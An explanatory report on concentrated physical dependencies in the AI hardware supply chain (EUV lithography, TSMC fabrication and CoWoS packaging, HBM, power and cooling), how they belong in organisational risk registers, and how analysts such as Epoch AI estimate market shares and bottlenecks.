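# Physical Chokepoints in the AI Hardware Supply Chain and Their Place in AI Risk Registers

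## What are physical chokepoints, threat surfaces and risk registers?

A large AI system needs thousands of specialised chips, fast memory beside each one, and a building with enough electricity and cooling to run them. Several steps in this supply chain depend on something that only one company in the world, or only three, can supply. A physical chokepoint is a supplier, site, material or service that many AI systems depend on and that nobody can replace quickly. Organisations usually track such dependencies in a risk register, a running list of their risks that estimates how likely and how harmful each one is and names the person responsible for it.

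*Supply chain* (Brackett, 2026), an issue brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, counts software, data and models in the AI supply chain along with raw materials and factories. People can replace software and data in hours by copying them, but a chip factory takes years to build.

### From blueprint to running rack

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for AI calculations. Nvidia's Blackwell GPU is a typical example, and most of the important companies in the supply chain are involved in producing it or getting it to a data centre.

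Engineers start by deciding what the chip must do. They then create an abstract model of the circuit and use software to turn it into a physical layout. This work takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. Engineers draw the layout for one manufacturing process, following rules that the factory supplies in advance. So Nvidia depends on its manufacturer well before production begins, and moving to another factory would mean redoing much of the layout.

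Mask makers then turn the layout into photomasks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. A lithography machine projects those patterns onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. According to ASML's *EUV lithography systems*, this technology is unique to ASML, a Dutch company. Processor factories and memory makers both depend on its machines.

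Lithography is one part of wafer fabrication, which for Nvidia happens at Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Over hundreds of steps, machines repeatedly lay down a film on a wafer about 300 millimetres across, print a pattern and etch away what the pattern leaves exposed, until the transistors and their wiring are complete. The factory also needs very pure silicon and a range of special chemicals and gases. TSMC makes nearly all the world's AI chips, whether Nvidia, Google, Amazon or AMD designed them, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, a primer by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends.

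A processor this fast would spend most of its time waiting for data from ordinary memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies data faster by stacking memory chips and wiring them together vertically. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of it and ship it to TSMC, so every designer of leading accelerators depends on those three companies as well.

TSMC next joins the processor and memory in one package, a step called advanced packaging. The main method is CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), which places the processor and HBM stacks side by side on a thin, densely wired layer of silicon. Conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains. An accelerator therefore depends on TSMC both to make its processor and to package it with the memory, and a finished processor cannot be used until a packaging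 line is free.

After testing, manufacturers mount the packages on boards, the boards in servers and the servers in racks. Nvidia's NVL72 rack holds 72 Blackwell GPUs in a cabinet a little over two metres tall. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data centre, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid coolant carries it from metal plates on the chips to a water circuit, and chillers outside the building expel it. Electricity comes from the grid, from gas turbines on the site or from both, usually with diesel generators in reserve. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025), each extra megawatt in the American build-out also requires substations, high-voltage lines and cooling equipment. Everyone who uses the rack depends on this equipment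 and on whoever runs the local grid.

### Chokepoint, threat surface, disruption, sabotage

ASML's EUV machines are the clearest chokepoint in the AI hardware supply chain, because all the leading chip factories use them and no other company makes them. A chokepoint supplier must also be hard to replace, because relying on a single supplier would be only a minor problem if another firm could start making the part within a week.

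An input can be a chokepoint without being scarce. Epoch AI estimates that the four leading US designers of AI chips used only about 11% of the world's most advanced processor wafers in 2024 and 2025, so they could get more by outbidding phone and PC makers. Memory and packaging were in shorter supply. TSMC's wafers were still a chokepoint, because the designers would have had almost no other supplier if TSMC had stopped production.

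A threat surface is all the points at which a system can be attacked or fail. The term broadens *attack surface*, an older term from computer security. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines an attack surface as the points on the edge of a system, component or environment where an attacker can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. A threat surface also includes the places where things can break without an attacker. For the Blackwell rack, it includes the login page and the software, but also the power feed, the coolant loop, the door to the room and the lorry that delivered the hardware. Some of it is in plain view, since chillers have to stand outdoors, and Epoch AI finds large AI data centres by looking for chillers in satellite images.

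Disruption means a loss of supply or service from any cause, including events far from the chip industry and not aimed at it. In April 2026, when the Iran war had effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, Axios reported in *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* (2026) that the war was threatening industrial inputs that chip manufacturers need.

Sabotage is deliberate damage or tampering meant to stop or corrupt a system. Chan (2026), in *Iran’s revenge*, reported for the Associated Press that Iranian drones had directly struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third in Bahrain. Two direct hits on one company's buildings look like sabotage, though intent is harder to establish than damage, and the Bahrain site may have been damaged by accident. Whether damage is deliberate matters most when estimating likelihood,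 because past fires are some guide to future fires, but a saboteur chooses where and when to act.

### The three things security protects

*Data Integrity*, a NIST guide (Cawthra, Ekstrom et al., 2020), sets out the usual three aims of information security. Confidentiality means that only authorised people see or disclose information. Integrity means that information is authentic and that nobody improperly alters or destroys it. Availability means that people can access and use information reliably and on time. Physical events can damage all three, although discussions of them tend to focus on hackers.

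Discarded hardware can leak confidential data. Morgan Stanley's US wealth management business hired a moving and storage company with no experience of destroying data to dispose of thousands of hard drives and servers, and some of them were auctioned online with customer data still on them. According to Fortune's *Morgan Stanley fined $35 million after customer data auctioned off online* (2022), the devices had encryption software that nobody had ever activated, and the bank heard about the sale from an IT consultant in Oklahoma who had bought some of the drives. The hardware held personal information on some 15 million customers, according to The Record's *Morgan Stanley to pay $35 million fee for ‘astonishing’ customer data disposal*. Servers still in use can leak data too. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks in which a person with physical access to a server extracts secrets from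 memory that the processor encrypts, and it rates closely guarded data centres as more resistant.

NIST's definition of integrity covers destruction, so a fire can cause a loss of integrity. A fire at a South Korean government data centre in September 2025 destroyed about 858 terabytes of officials' working files, according to The Asia Business Daily's *858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost in Fire*. The files were on an internal drive with 125,000 users and no backup, though an official believed that final versions of reports survived in another system. The fire also caused a larger loss of availability by putting 647 government systems out of service, of which staff had restored 110 a week later.

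In the Gulf, the main loss was availability. AWS reported structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from fire-fighting. In a statement carried by Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), the company said it expected recovery to be "prolonged given the nature of the physical damage involved". Chan noted that the effects stayed local, whereas earlier AWS failures that began in software had spread around the world. Physical damage tends to affect fewer people than a bad software update but to take much longer to fix.

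### Flow and stock

The chips already running in data centres are a stock, and the chips that factories add each month are a flow. Losing the stock is very different from losing the flow, but people who talk about "the AI supply chain failing" often mean both at once.

By Epoch AI's count, the five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million AI chips by late 2025, and the computing capacity added each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If the total stock grows at the same pace, it increases by a factor of 2^(3/9), or about 1.26, in three months. A three-month halt in new chips would therefore leave the world with about a fifth less computing power than it would otherwise have had (1 − 1/1.26 ≈ 0.21), while existing machines kept running. The shortfall would also be delayed, because wafers already past the blocked step would continue through packaging and assembly.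 FPRI compares the supply of computing hardware to that of oil, which also flows through chains that are "slow, exposed, and politically entangled", but unlike oil, which is used up when burned, an accelerator keeps working for years.

Losing power or cooling quickly affects the stock of installed hardware. A rack without electricity stops at once unless batteries or generators take over. A cooling failure leaves little more time. A single rack can draw 100 kilowatts, enough to heat 100 litres of water by about 14°C every minute, so once the coolant stops moving, the machines must cut their load or shut down within minutes at most.

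These failures have narrower effects than a halt in production. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that 13 large US data centres accounted for about 15% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide by late 2025, an average of a little over 1% each. Losing one would barely change the world total, though one company might rely on it for most of its model training. If the chips survive, they can run again when the power returns. If they burn, the owner has to compete with every other buyer for newly made chips to replace them.

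Electricity also limits how many new chips are installed, because chips sit in warehouses when the grid cannot power the data centers meant to hold them.

### What a risk register contains

*Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), NIST's guidance on registers, uses the US government's definition of risk, "the effect of uncertainty on objectives", and urges organisations to write each risk as a short scenario. In one example, which involves no hacker, builders cut a fibre-optic cable unprotected by conduit, the data centre loses its connection, and the company's financial systems become unavailable. The scenario includes the source of the trouble, the event, the weakness that let it happen, the asset and the consequence.

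Their template has twelve columns:

| Column | What goes in it |
|---|---|
| ID | A number for referring to the risk |
| Priority | Its rank, or a level such as high, moderate or low |
| Risk description | The scenario in brief |
| Risk category | A common theme, so that similar risks can sit together |
| Likelihood | The estimated chance of the scenario, before any new response |
| Impact | The estimated consequences, before any new response |
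| Exposure rating | Likelihood and impact combined |
| Response type | The kind of action, such as reducing the risk or accepting it |
| Response cost | The estimated cost of that action |
| Response description | What the organisation will do |
| Risk owner | The person or office accountable for the risk |
| Status | Where matters stand now |

In the simplest scheme, exposure is likelihood multiplied by impact. An organisation may add a column for residual risk, the risk that remains after the chosen measures are in place. Dates of past and future reviews usually go in a longer record linked to the entry, which keeps the register short enough to read.

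Quinn and colleagues want a register for each high-value system and each organisation within a larger enterprise, such as a bureau within a government department. Staff at higher levels merge these registers, put their scores on a common scale and rank the results, so that directors and senior officials see a short list of the most serious risks. This process can miss a chokepoint. For example, ten departments may each record a modest dependence on the same cloud provider, and the danger becomes clear only when someone combines the ten entries.

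### Operators, cloud customers and service buyers

How a hardware risk looks in a register depends on how far the organisation stands from the machines.

An operator runs its own AI hardware, as Google does with the accelerators it designs for its own data centres. It has to secure the chips, electricity and cooling itself, so nearly every link described above can appear in its register as a direct risk. It can also do the most to reduce these risks, by ordering early, holding spares or building a second site.

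Cloud customers, who rent computing capacity from an operator, cannot inspect its chillers but can choose where their work runs. AWS divides its data centres into 39 geographic regions, each with at least three availability zones. These zones are separate groups of data centres within 100 kilometres of one another, meant to fail independently. Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan that losing one data centre would matter relatively little to Amazon's operations, but losing several in the same zone could leave too little capacity. After the drone strikes, AWS advised customers to move from the affected part of the Middle East to other regions. Moving an ordinary website is fairly routine, but moving AI work requires idle accelerators in the other region, and the leaders of most big AI companies say they cannot buy as many as they want.

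A service buyer, such as a law firm with chatbot subscriptions, pays for a finished AI product. It may not know which chips the product runs on or in which country, and its supplier may itself be a cloud customer. The buyer controls the contract and the choice of a second supplier. A second supplier protects it against an outage at the first, but less well against the loss of a cloud region that both suppliers rent from, and hardly at all against a long halt at the factory that makes the chips for both.

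## Why treat hardware supply as a separate kind of AI risk?

People who want organisations to treat dependence on a few hardware suppliers as a separate kind of AI risk rely on five claims:

1. Nobody can patch a physical failure.
2. Replacing what is lost takes months or years.
3. Many users fail together, because they depend on the same few suppliers.
4. The causes include governments and wars.
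5. The people who manage model and software risk do not control the factories, power lines and buildings.

If these claims hold, an organisation that files a halt in chip supply under "cybersecurity" will probably assign it to the wrong person and plan the wrong response.

### Who makes the case

Brackett's June 2026 brief for the Atlantic Council, cited above, is about American strategy. Brackett warns of "disruption, coercion, and strategic dependency" in the AI supply chain, and thinks government action has come nowhere near solving the concentration of advanced chipmaking. The brief is a chapter of *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), the final report of an Atlantic Council commission whose members included staff of Nvidia, AMD, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Anthropic. Some of those companies have an interest in the brief's conclusion, since Brackett asks Congress for more money for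 American chip packaging. The commission does not attribute its findings to any one member.

Melina Beykou makes a broader claim in *How AI is Quietly Becoming a Supply Chain Problem*, a 2026 guest commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. Beykou thinks that relying on so few factories to make and package leading chips is a problem whether or not anyone distrusts them, and that a crisis there could bring "whole economies to a standstill". The commentary's example is smaller in scale. In November 2025, export controls on chips from China made by Nexperia, a supplier to carmakers, disrupted the car industry after the Dutch government moved to take over the company's European facility.

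The third text is *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (March 2026), a report by Plexal, a British innovation company, and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre (GCSCC). It places chips, servers, power and cooling in a "hardware" layer beneath cloud platforms, models and applications, and finds that organisations increasingly rely on parts they do not control. None of the three makes all five claims, and all three cover software, data and models at greater length than hardware.

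### How well the claims hold up

Software cannot rebuild a burnt server, but it can sometimes restore the service on fewer machines. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes one method, quantisation, which stores a model's parameters with less precision. Going from 32 bits to 8 cuts the memory they need to a quarter, perhaps with some loss of accuracy. Many operators already run their models at low precision, so they have less memory left to save this way.

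Replacing a lost supplier takes months or years, but a lost machine can often be replaced sooner. A technician can swap a failed server for a spare in an afternoon. New capacity takes much longer, and *Artificial Intelligence* (Akimitsu, 2026), an economics paper on the inputs that AI needs, gives some of the waiting times. A new American power generator typically waits about five years for permission to connect to the grid. Transmission lines can take four to eight years to build, and a mine often takes a decade or more from discovery to first production.

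The evidence that many users fail together is strongest for the early stages of production. Making a chip can take more than a thousand steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), and one missing input can stop output at much later stages. Akimitsu also cites Barrot and Sauvagnat (2016), who found that natural disasters at suppliers caused large losses for their customers, mainly when the customers could not easily replace the input.

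Having many AI providers can hide this common dependence. Akimitsu compares markets with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which squares each supplier's percentage share and adds up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Use of leading AI models scores about 1,150, roughly the same as a market split equally among nine firms. Advanced packaging, where TSMC has about 90%, scores 8,100. A customer could spread its work over several model providers and still depend on one packager. Damage to a data centre, by contrast, affects far fewer users, as the Gulf drone strikes showed.

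Hardware supply is a separate kind of risk because governments can disrupt it by methods other than the hacking they use against software. A state can openly and legally stop a shipment by refusing an export licence, and a firewall cannot protect the buyer from that. It can also threaten buildings. About a month after the Gulf strikes, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia as possible military targets and threatened a $30 billion data centre in the United Arab Emirates, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* (2026). Iran did not carry out the threatened strike.

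In the Oxford report's survey, 78% of participants said that their organisations had limited or partial visibility of their AI supply chain. The survey had 18 respondents from 13 organisations, many of them in security or technology, and it covered the whole supply chain, including models and data, so we can learn little from it about hardware in particular. Beykou more usefully explains that users often lack the contractual power to make demands of distant suppliers, and that each supplier can reasonably answer that it is only one link in a longer chain. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) also treats responsibility for managing these risks as an open question. The same problems apply to borrowed software, however, so lack of control is a reason to name the right owner for each risk but not, by itself, a reason to treat hardware separately.

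### How a supplier becomes a weapon

Concentration gives leverage to governments as well as companies. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) call this "weaponized interdependence", and their explanation starts with ordinary business decisions. In a network of nodes, such as banks or factories, newcomers tend to connect to the nodes that already have the most connections, and large nodes often become cheaper or better as they grow. A few nodes become hubs without anyone needing to plan it, and once this has happened, a single company can do little to change it.

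Their main example is SWIFT, which banks use to send one another payment instructions. European and American banks founded it in 1973 to replace slow and insecure telegrams. In 1977 some 500 firms in 22 countries used it, and by 2016 it connected about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries. By then, governments with authority over SWIFT could use it in ways its founders had not intended. They could read the traffic to learn what their rivals were doing, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards can watch everyone. They could also shut a country out, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect.

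A government can use a hub in this way only if it has legal or physical authority over the hub and the laws and agencies to enforce its orders. SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, so the United States had to work with its European allies. The United States could make American internet companies hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for ordering them to cut other countries off.

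Farrell and Newman tested their theory on finance and the internet and mentioned supply chains only as an area with anecdotal evidence, but it fits chips well. ASML became the only maker of EUV machines and TSMC the main packager of accelerators through business and engineering, and both companies have a home government. Chipmaking may even give a government more power than finance does, because its stages follow one another. A country with the only supplier for one stage can block every later stage by itself. When suppliers are in several countries, governments have to act together. HBM comes from two South Korean companies and one American one, so neither country could cut off the supply alone. Brackett similarly says the effect of American restrictions on chip exports to China depends partly on whether allies impose matching ones.

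Leverage has limits. The theory does not cover goods that have many suppliers and need no shared network, and a threatened country can look for a way round the hub. Brackett reports that smuggling and Chinese substitutes have weakened the American controls. Companies can also use their position. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) notes that suppliers of scarce inputs can choose whom to serve and on what terms, so a small buyer may lose its supply without any government being involved.

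### Objections

Some security specialists would say that AI hardware faces much the same risks as any other hardware. Joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partners in March 2026 leans toward this view, since it keeps general supply-chain security in force, according to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*. However, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), from New Zealand's NCSC, also refers to "unique supply chain risks" from AI. The objection holds for tampering, because a malicious change to a server's firmware (the software built into its hardware) works the same way whether the server runs a chatbot or a payroll system.

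This advice covers hardware shortages much less. Smith and Ingram, who work at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, count hardware as one of five parts of the AI threat landscape, but the hardware threats they list are hidden circuits and ways to steal a model from a chip. The Oxford report's similar list of hardware weaknesses includes dependence on restricted chip supply, but it treats this as a risk of compromised chips getting in rather than a shortage. An organisation could follow all this advice and still have no plan for a year without hardware deliveries.

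Akimitsu argues that the price of some inputs hardly matters, in response to another objection, that a shortage is a business problem in which prices rise and buyers wait but nobody has attacked anything. Gallium, a metal that some chips need, makes up a tiny share of their cost. If it were 0.1%, a tenfold rise in its price would make a chip only 0.9% more expensive to make, but without gallium the factory could not make the chip at all. China produces about 99% of the world's primary gallium, and banned its export to the United States in 2024.

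This works less well for HBM and packaging, which account for much more of an accelerator's cost than gallium does. A shortage of either raises prices, and for many buyers that is a budget problem. It becomes more than that when the missing hardware stops a service other people rely on. A hospital whose diagnostic system is down needs a fallback whether or not anyone meant to cause the shortage.

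Critics argue that ordinary continuity planning and supplier management may already cover all of this, and the three texts mostly agree. Brackett advises policymakers to "avoid reinventing the wheel", Beykou wants to sharpen existing supply-chain security for AI, and the Oxford report calls mapping the AI supply chain a "sub-item" of wider supply chain risk management. In *Beyond Zero Trust*, a column for the technology newspaper DIGITIMES, Jui (2026) wants firms to ask what good purchasing departments have always asked: which suppliers they rely on, whether they depend too heavily on a few, and how they would cope if an important one failed.

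The argument justifies a separate line in the register for hardware supply, but not a new profession or framework. Continuity plans usually assume that a substitute exists somewhere, so they name a second site or vendor and go no further. If both vendors buy from the same factory, the plan looks complete but fails when the factory does. Software security reviews are unlikely to find this problem, since nothing is wrong with either vendor's software.

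Finally, bottlenecks change, so a register entry about this year's scarce part may be useless in two years. Akimitsu shows that some chokepoints are less permanent than they look. Gallium occurs in the ore from which refiners make alumina, the raw material for aluminium. Western plants refine about a third of the world's alumina but recover almost no gallium. By one estimate, existing ore and zinc processing could yield five times today's gallium output without new mines.

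Other countries could have produced gallium for years, but Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan all stopped when cheaper Chinese metal arrived, and a company that builds a new plant has to fear being undercut too. Workarounds can also depend on the same few suppliers. Some developers want to avoid the crowded grid by generating power on site, but RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks* found that such projects need many of the same vulnerable components as grid-connected ones. In its illustrative scenarios, supply disruptions reduced the new grid-connected capacity available by 2030 by 7% to 31%, compared with a case without further delays. Because bottlenecks move, it makes sense to review the register entry often and to name the function at risk, such as "power for the training cluster", as well as the part that is scarce today.

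### What is specific to AI

Part of this exposure belongs to AI, and part belongs to anyone who owns a computer.

| Dependency | Mostly AI or shared? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators | Mostly AI | Most ordinary software runs on general-purpose processors |
| HBM | Mostly AI | Ordinary servers use conventional memory, though the same three companies make much of that too |
| Racks above 100 kilowatts | Mostly AI | They need liquid cooling, which most older data centres lack |
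| EUV machines and advanced wafers | Shared | Phones and PCs use them as well |
| Gallium and other raw materials | Shared | Many kinds of electronics need them |
| Transformers and grid connections | Shared | Factories and homes need them too |
| Fire, flood or a drone strike | Shared | Any building can suffer them |

Field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that customers can reconfigure after manufacture, fit neither group neatly because they run some AI models but also serve defence and telecommunications. Brackett argues that policymakers have neglected them in favour of GPUs. FPGAs are made with older production processes, in which China has built huge state-backed capacity, so a plan that covers only the newest chips would miss them.

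The top three rows are the clearest candidates for an AI risk register, because an organisation's other plans probably do not mention them. For the shared dependencies, the organisation can usually point to an existing entry, but it should check whether the recovery plan works for AI. Help Net Security puts the power draw of AI racks at between 30 and 250 kilowatts, and older data centres cannot run them without rebuilding. A company's fire plan may move its servers to an older building that could take over the payroll the same day but could not power the AI system.

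## How concentrated is the supply of AI chips and memory?

Five companies design most of the world's AI accelerators, but they mostly rely on the same few manufacturers. A buyer who switches brands therefore usually still depends on the same factories.

### What a market share counts

Published shares for these companies can seem to contradict one another because they count different things. Nvidia's share of the AI chip business ranges from 7% to 74%:

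| What the share counts | Nvidia's share | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, among four large suppliers | About 74% | Mid-2026 |
| HBM used, by value | 69% | 2025 |
| Computing power shipped | 62.5% | April to June 2026 |
| CoWoS packaging used | 58.5% | 2025 |
| Accelerators shipped in China, by number | 34% | January to June 2026 |
| Advanced processor wafers used | 7.4% | 2025 |

Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, named after Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Its *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number sold, so one of Google's seventh-generation TPUs counts as about 2.3 H100s. Google came second on this measure with a 25.4% share, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*. Google is gaining ground, as TPU shipments from Broadcom, which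 builds the chips with Google, doubled in the following quarter to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Nvidia's share of sales is higher partly because it charges more. Epoch AI puts its gross margin on GPUs at around 75%, meaning that about three-quarters of the price is left after Nvidia pays to make the chip. Google designs its own chips and pays Broadcom to supply them, so a TPU generates less revenue for the same computing power. The 74% is Nvidia's share of combined quarterly sales: $89 billion for its data-centre business, $16.7 billion for Broadcom's AI chips, $8.5 billion for AMD's data-centre business and about $6 billion for Amazon's chips, which bring in more than $25 billion a year according to Mint's *Nvidia’s trillion-dollar chip market has friends and foes closing in*. The figure is rough because the quarters do not quite match, Nvidia's sales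 include networking equipment and AMD's include ordinary server processors.

Chip counts ignore differences in size and speed. Mediafax's *SUA au încercat să oprească avansul tehnologic al Chinei* (2026) cites the market researcher IDC's finding that Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026 and Huawei 572,000. Just over half of the 2 million accelerators sold there were specialised processors rather than GPUs, and a small one counts the same as Nvidia's largest GPU. American export rules also keep Nvidia's best chips out of China, so its share there is a poor guide to its share elsewhere.

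Shares of computing power can mislead, because some work depends as much on memory as on speed. Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up about 50% of the peak computing power of all AI chips sold by mid-2026, but about 73% of the estimated capacity for running AI agents, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Epoch AI's estimates. The 73% was calculated from specifications, and when Epoch AI checked it against a real model, Kimi K3, the newest Blackwell system reached about half the predicted throughput.

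### Who supplies each layer

TSMC took a record 72.5% of the revenue of the world's foundries, which make chips that other companies design, in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026). TrendForce put Samsung second with 5.9% and SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, third with 5.4% (The Tribune, *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*, 2026).

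These shares understate how much AI depends on TSMC, because they include simpler chips for televisions and other consumer goods. Epoch AI assumes TSMC has 90% (range 85% to 95%) of the world's capacity for wafers at 5 nanometres and below, which accelerators need. It bases this on analysts' estimates, some of which may include older 7-nanometre production.

A designer that wanted to leave TSMC would have to spend a year or more on a new layout and find capacity at another manufacturer. TSMC cannot add capacity quickly either. In October 2026 it announced another 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, which should start production in the first half of 2028, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the company's results call.

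Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* notes that TSMC also controls essentially all CoWoS packaging. Intel sells a rival method called EMIB. On the same results call, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors that TSMC was mass-producing packages five times as large as the area a lithography machine can print in one exposure, and that it was probably the only company able to do so. Wei has an interest in making that claim, but if he is right, designers who need a package that large have no other supplier until a competitor can mass-produce them.

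HBM has more suppliers. By revenue, SK Hynix had 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026). A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%. Chip designers test each maker's new memory before ordering it in volume, a step called qualification. Samsung's recovery suggests that winning customers back can take about a year, even for one of the world's largest memory makers. A company that had never made HBM would need longer.

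The most likely newcomer is CXMT, a Chinese company that in the third quarter of 2026 had 9% of the market for DRAM, the ordinary computer memory from which HBM is made. The three HBM makers together had 88%, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026). So a buyer who cannot get HBM and redesigns a system around conventional memory will still mostly buy from the same three companies.

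Chipmakers can buy EUV machines only from ASML, which relies on one German company, Carl Zeiss SMT, for the mirrors that focus the light. ASML is also the only supplier of the next generation, High-NA EUV, which TSMC plans to adopt from 2030.

Accelerators also need cheaper parts with few suppliers. Each package sits on a substrate, a small board that connects it to the rest of the server, and most high-end substrates use an insulating film from the Japanese company Ajinomoto. Each server also has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that monitors and controls it even when the server is switched off. ASPEED Technology, in Taiwan, supplies most BMC chips. Changing either supplier would normally take months. A substrate maker would have to check that a new film did not crack or warp as the processor heated up, and a server maker would have to adapt its firmware to a new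 BMC and test it again.

### How Epoch AI estimates who uses what

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon do not publish how many wafers or memory stacks they use, so Epoch AI estimates the numbers from their financial reports. It then divides each estimate by world supply to get the companies' share of that component.

Epoch AI first estimates the number of chips. Nvidia reports revenue rather than units, so Epoch AI splits the revenue among chip models using the company's comments to investors, then divides by an estimated price. For the GB200, a version of Blackwell, it uses a range of $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU. Its estimate of Blackwell shipments up to October 2025 was 2.54 million, about 15% below the 3 million that Nvidia's chief executive disclosed.

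Epoch AI then shifts part of the demand back into the previous quarter, because a chip sold in April used its processor about ten weeks earlier and its packaging and memory about eight weeks earlier. It also adds chips that used factory capacity but never appeared in sales. For example, US export restrictions in April 2025 left Nvidia with an estimated 600,000 to 700,000 H20 chips, a model made for China, that it could not sell.

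Epoch AI then converts chips into components:

- CoWoS wafers = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)
- HBM spending = chips × gigabytes per chip × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

The yield is the fraction of packages that work. It appears in the HBM formula because a failed package takes its memory with it.

If Nvidia built a million B300s, each with 288 gigabytes of HBM, the memory would cost $4.3 billion at $15 a gigabyte, ignoring failures. That is about 12% of the $35 billion the world spent on HBM in 2025. Epoch AI's general range for HBM prices is $10 to $20 a gigabyte, which would put the share between 8% and 16%. An error in the assumed price can therefore change the estimated share by several percentage points.

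Supply also has to be estimated. TSMC reported $8.01 billion of revenue from 3-nanometre wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At about $20,000 a wafer, that is roughly 400,000 wafers, or 445,000 worldwide if TSMC has a 90% share. For HBM, Epoch AI relies on Micron's statements about the size of the market. TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI interpolates linearly between analysts' year-end figures.

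Epoch AI combines these uncertainties in a Monte Carlo simulation. It gives each uncertain input a low, a middle and a high value, picks a random value from each input's range, calculates the shares, and repeats this 10,000 times. It then reports the median and the range that contains 90% of the results. These results are only as reliable as the input ranges. In one version, Epoch AI drew every input independently, which makes the final range too narrow if several estimates are wrong in the same direction.

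Epoch AI's estimates of the four designers' share of advanced processor wafers in 2025 vary from 10% to 12% across its pages. Its estimates of their share of CoWoS are 87% in one calculation and over 90% in another. The estimates differ partly because the calculations assume different delays, 10 weeks or 16, between making a processor and selling the chip.

Outside estimates mostly agree with Epoch AI's. JP Morgan estimated that Nvidia used 192,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, against Epoch AI's 187,000, and TrendForce put Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 68%, against Epoch AI's 69%. The estimates for Google in 2025 are further apart, at 96,000 CoWoS wafers from JP Morgan and 81,000 from Epoch AI. Some of the agreement is circular, because Epoch AI's model uses some capacity figures from the industry site SemiWiki, and Epoch AI then cites SemiWiki's market shares as a check on the model's output.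 The annual figures can't settle differences of two or three percentage points, but they are good enough to show that AI uses most of the world's HBM and CoWoS and only about a tenth of its advanced processor wafers.

### Which layer held back production

A layer of the supply chain is binding when expanding it would let the industry build more accelerators and expanding any other layer would not. If AI uses a large share of a component's output, that suggests the component is binding but doesn't prove it.

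Packaging limited the supply of AI chips from late 2024 to early 2025. The four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded CoWoS capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month to about 66,000 by the end of 2025, and the four designers' share fell to around 85%.

HBM became the tighter constraint during 2025. The four designers used about two-thirds of the world's supply in 2024 and 97% in the last quarter of 2025. New chips needed far more of it: a B300 has 288 gigabytes, compared with 80 for an H100. American export controls also removed China as a large buyer from the end of December 2024, which freed supply for the American designers. Chinese companies stockpiled HBM in the weeks before the controls took effect, and Samsung alone shipped them an estimated 7 million stacks that December. Memory rose from 52% of the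 cost of AI chip components at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

The evidence on HBM supply in 2026 is mixed. In February, TrendForce's *HBM Industry Analysis* (2026) forecast that supply and demand would converge. In May, Epoch AI reported that all three HBM makers had effectively sold out and that the shortage would probably last through 2027. By September, TrendForce's *3Q26 HBM Market Dynamics and Forecast* (2026) described a tight market in which suppliers had gained pricing power.

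Prices are a poor guide to how scarce HBM is. TrendForce found that its average price dipped in 2026, which would be odd for the scarcest part of an accelerator, and expected a sharp rise in 2027. Counterpoint Research's analysts say HBM prices lagged behind those of conventional memory and are now catching up, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：三季度全球 DRAM 营收逼近 2000 亿美元，同比大增 369% 实现超级周期* (2026). The analysts expect memory to stay scarce because the main new factories will not start production until 2028.

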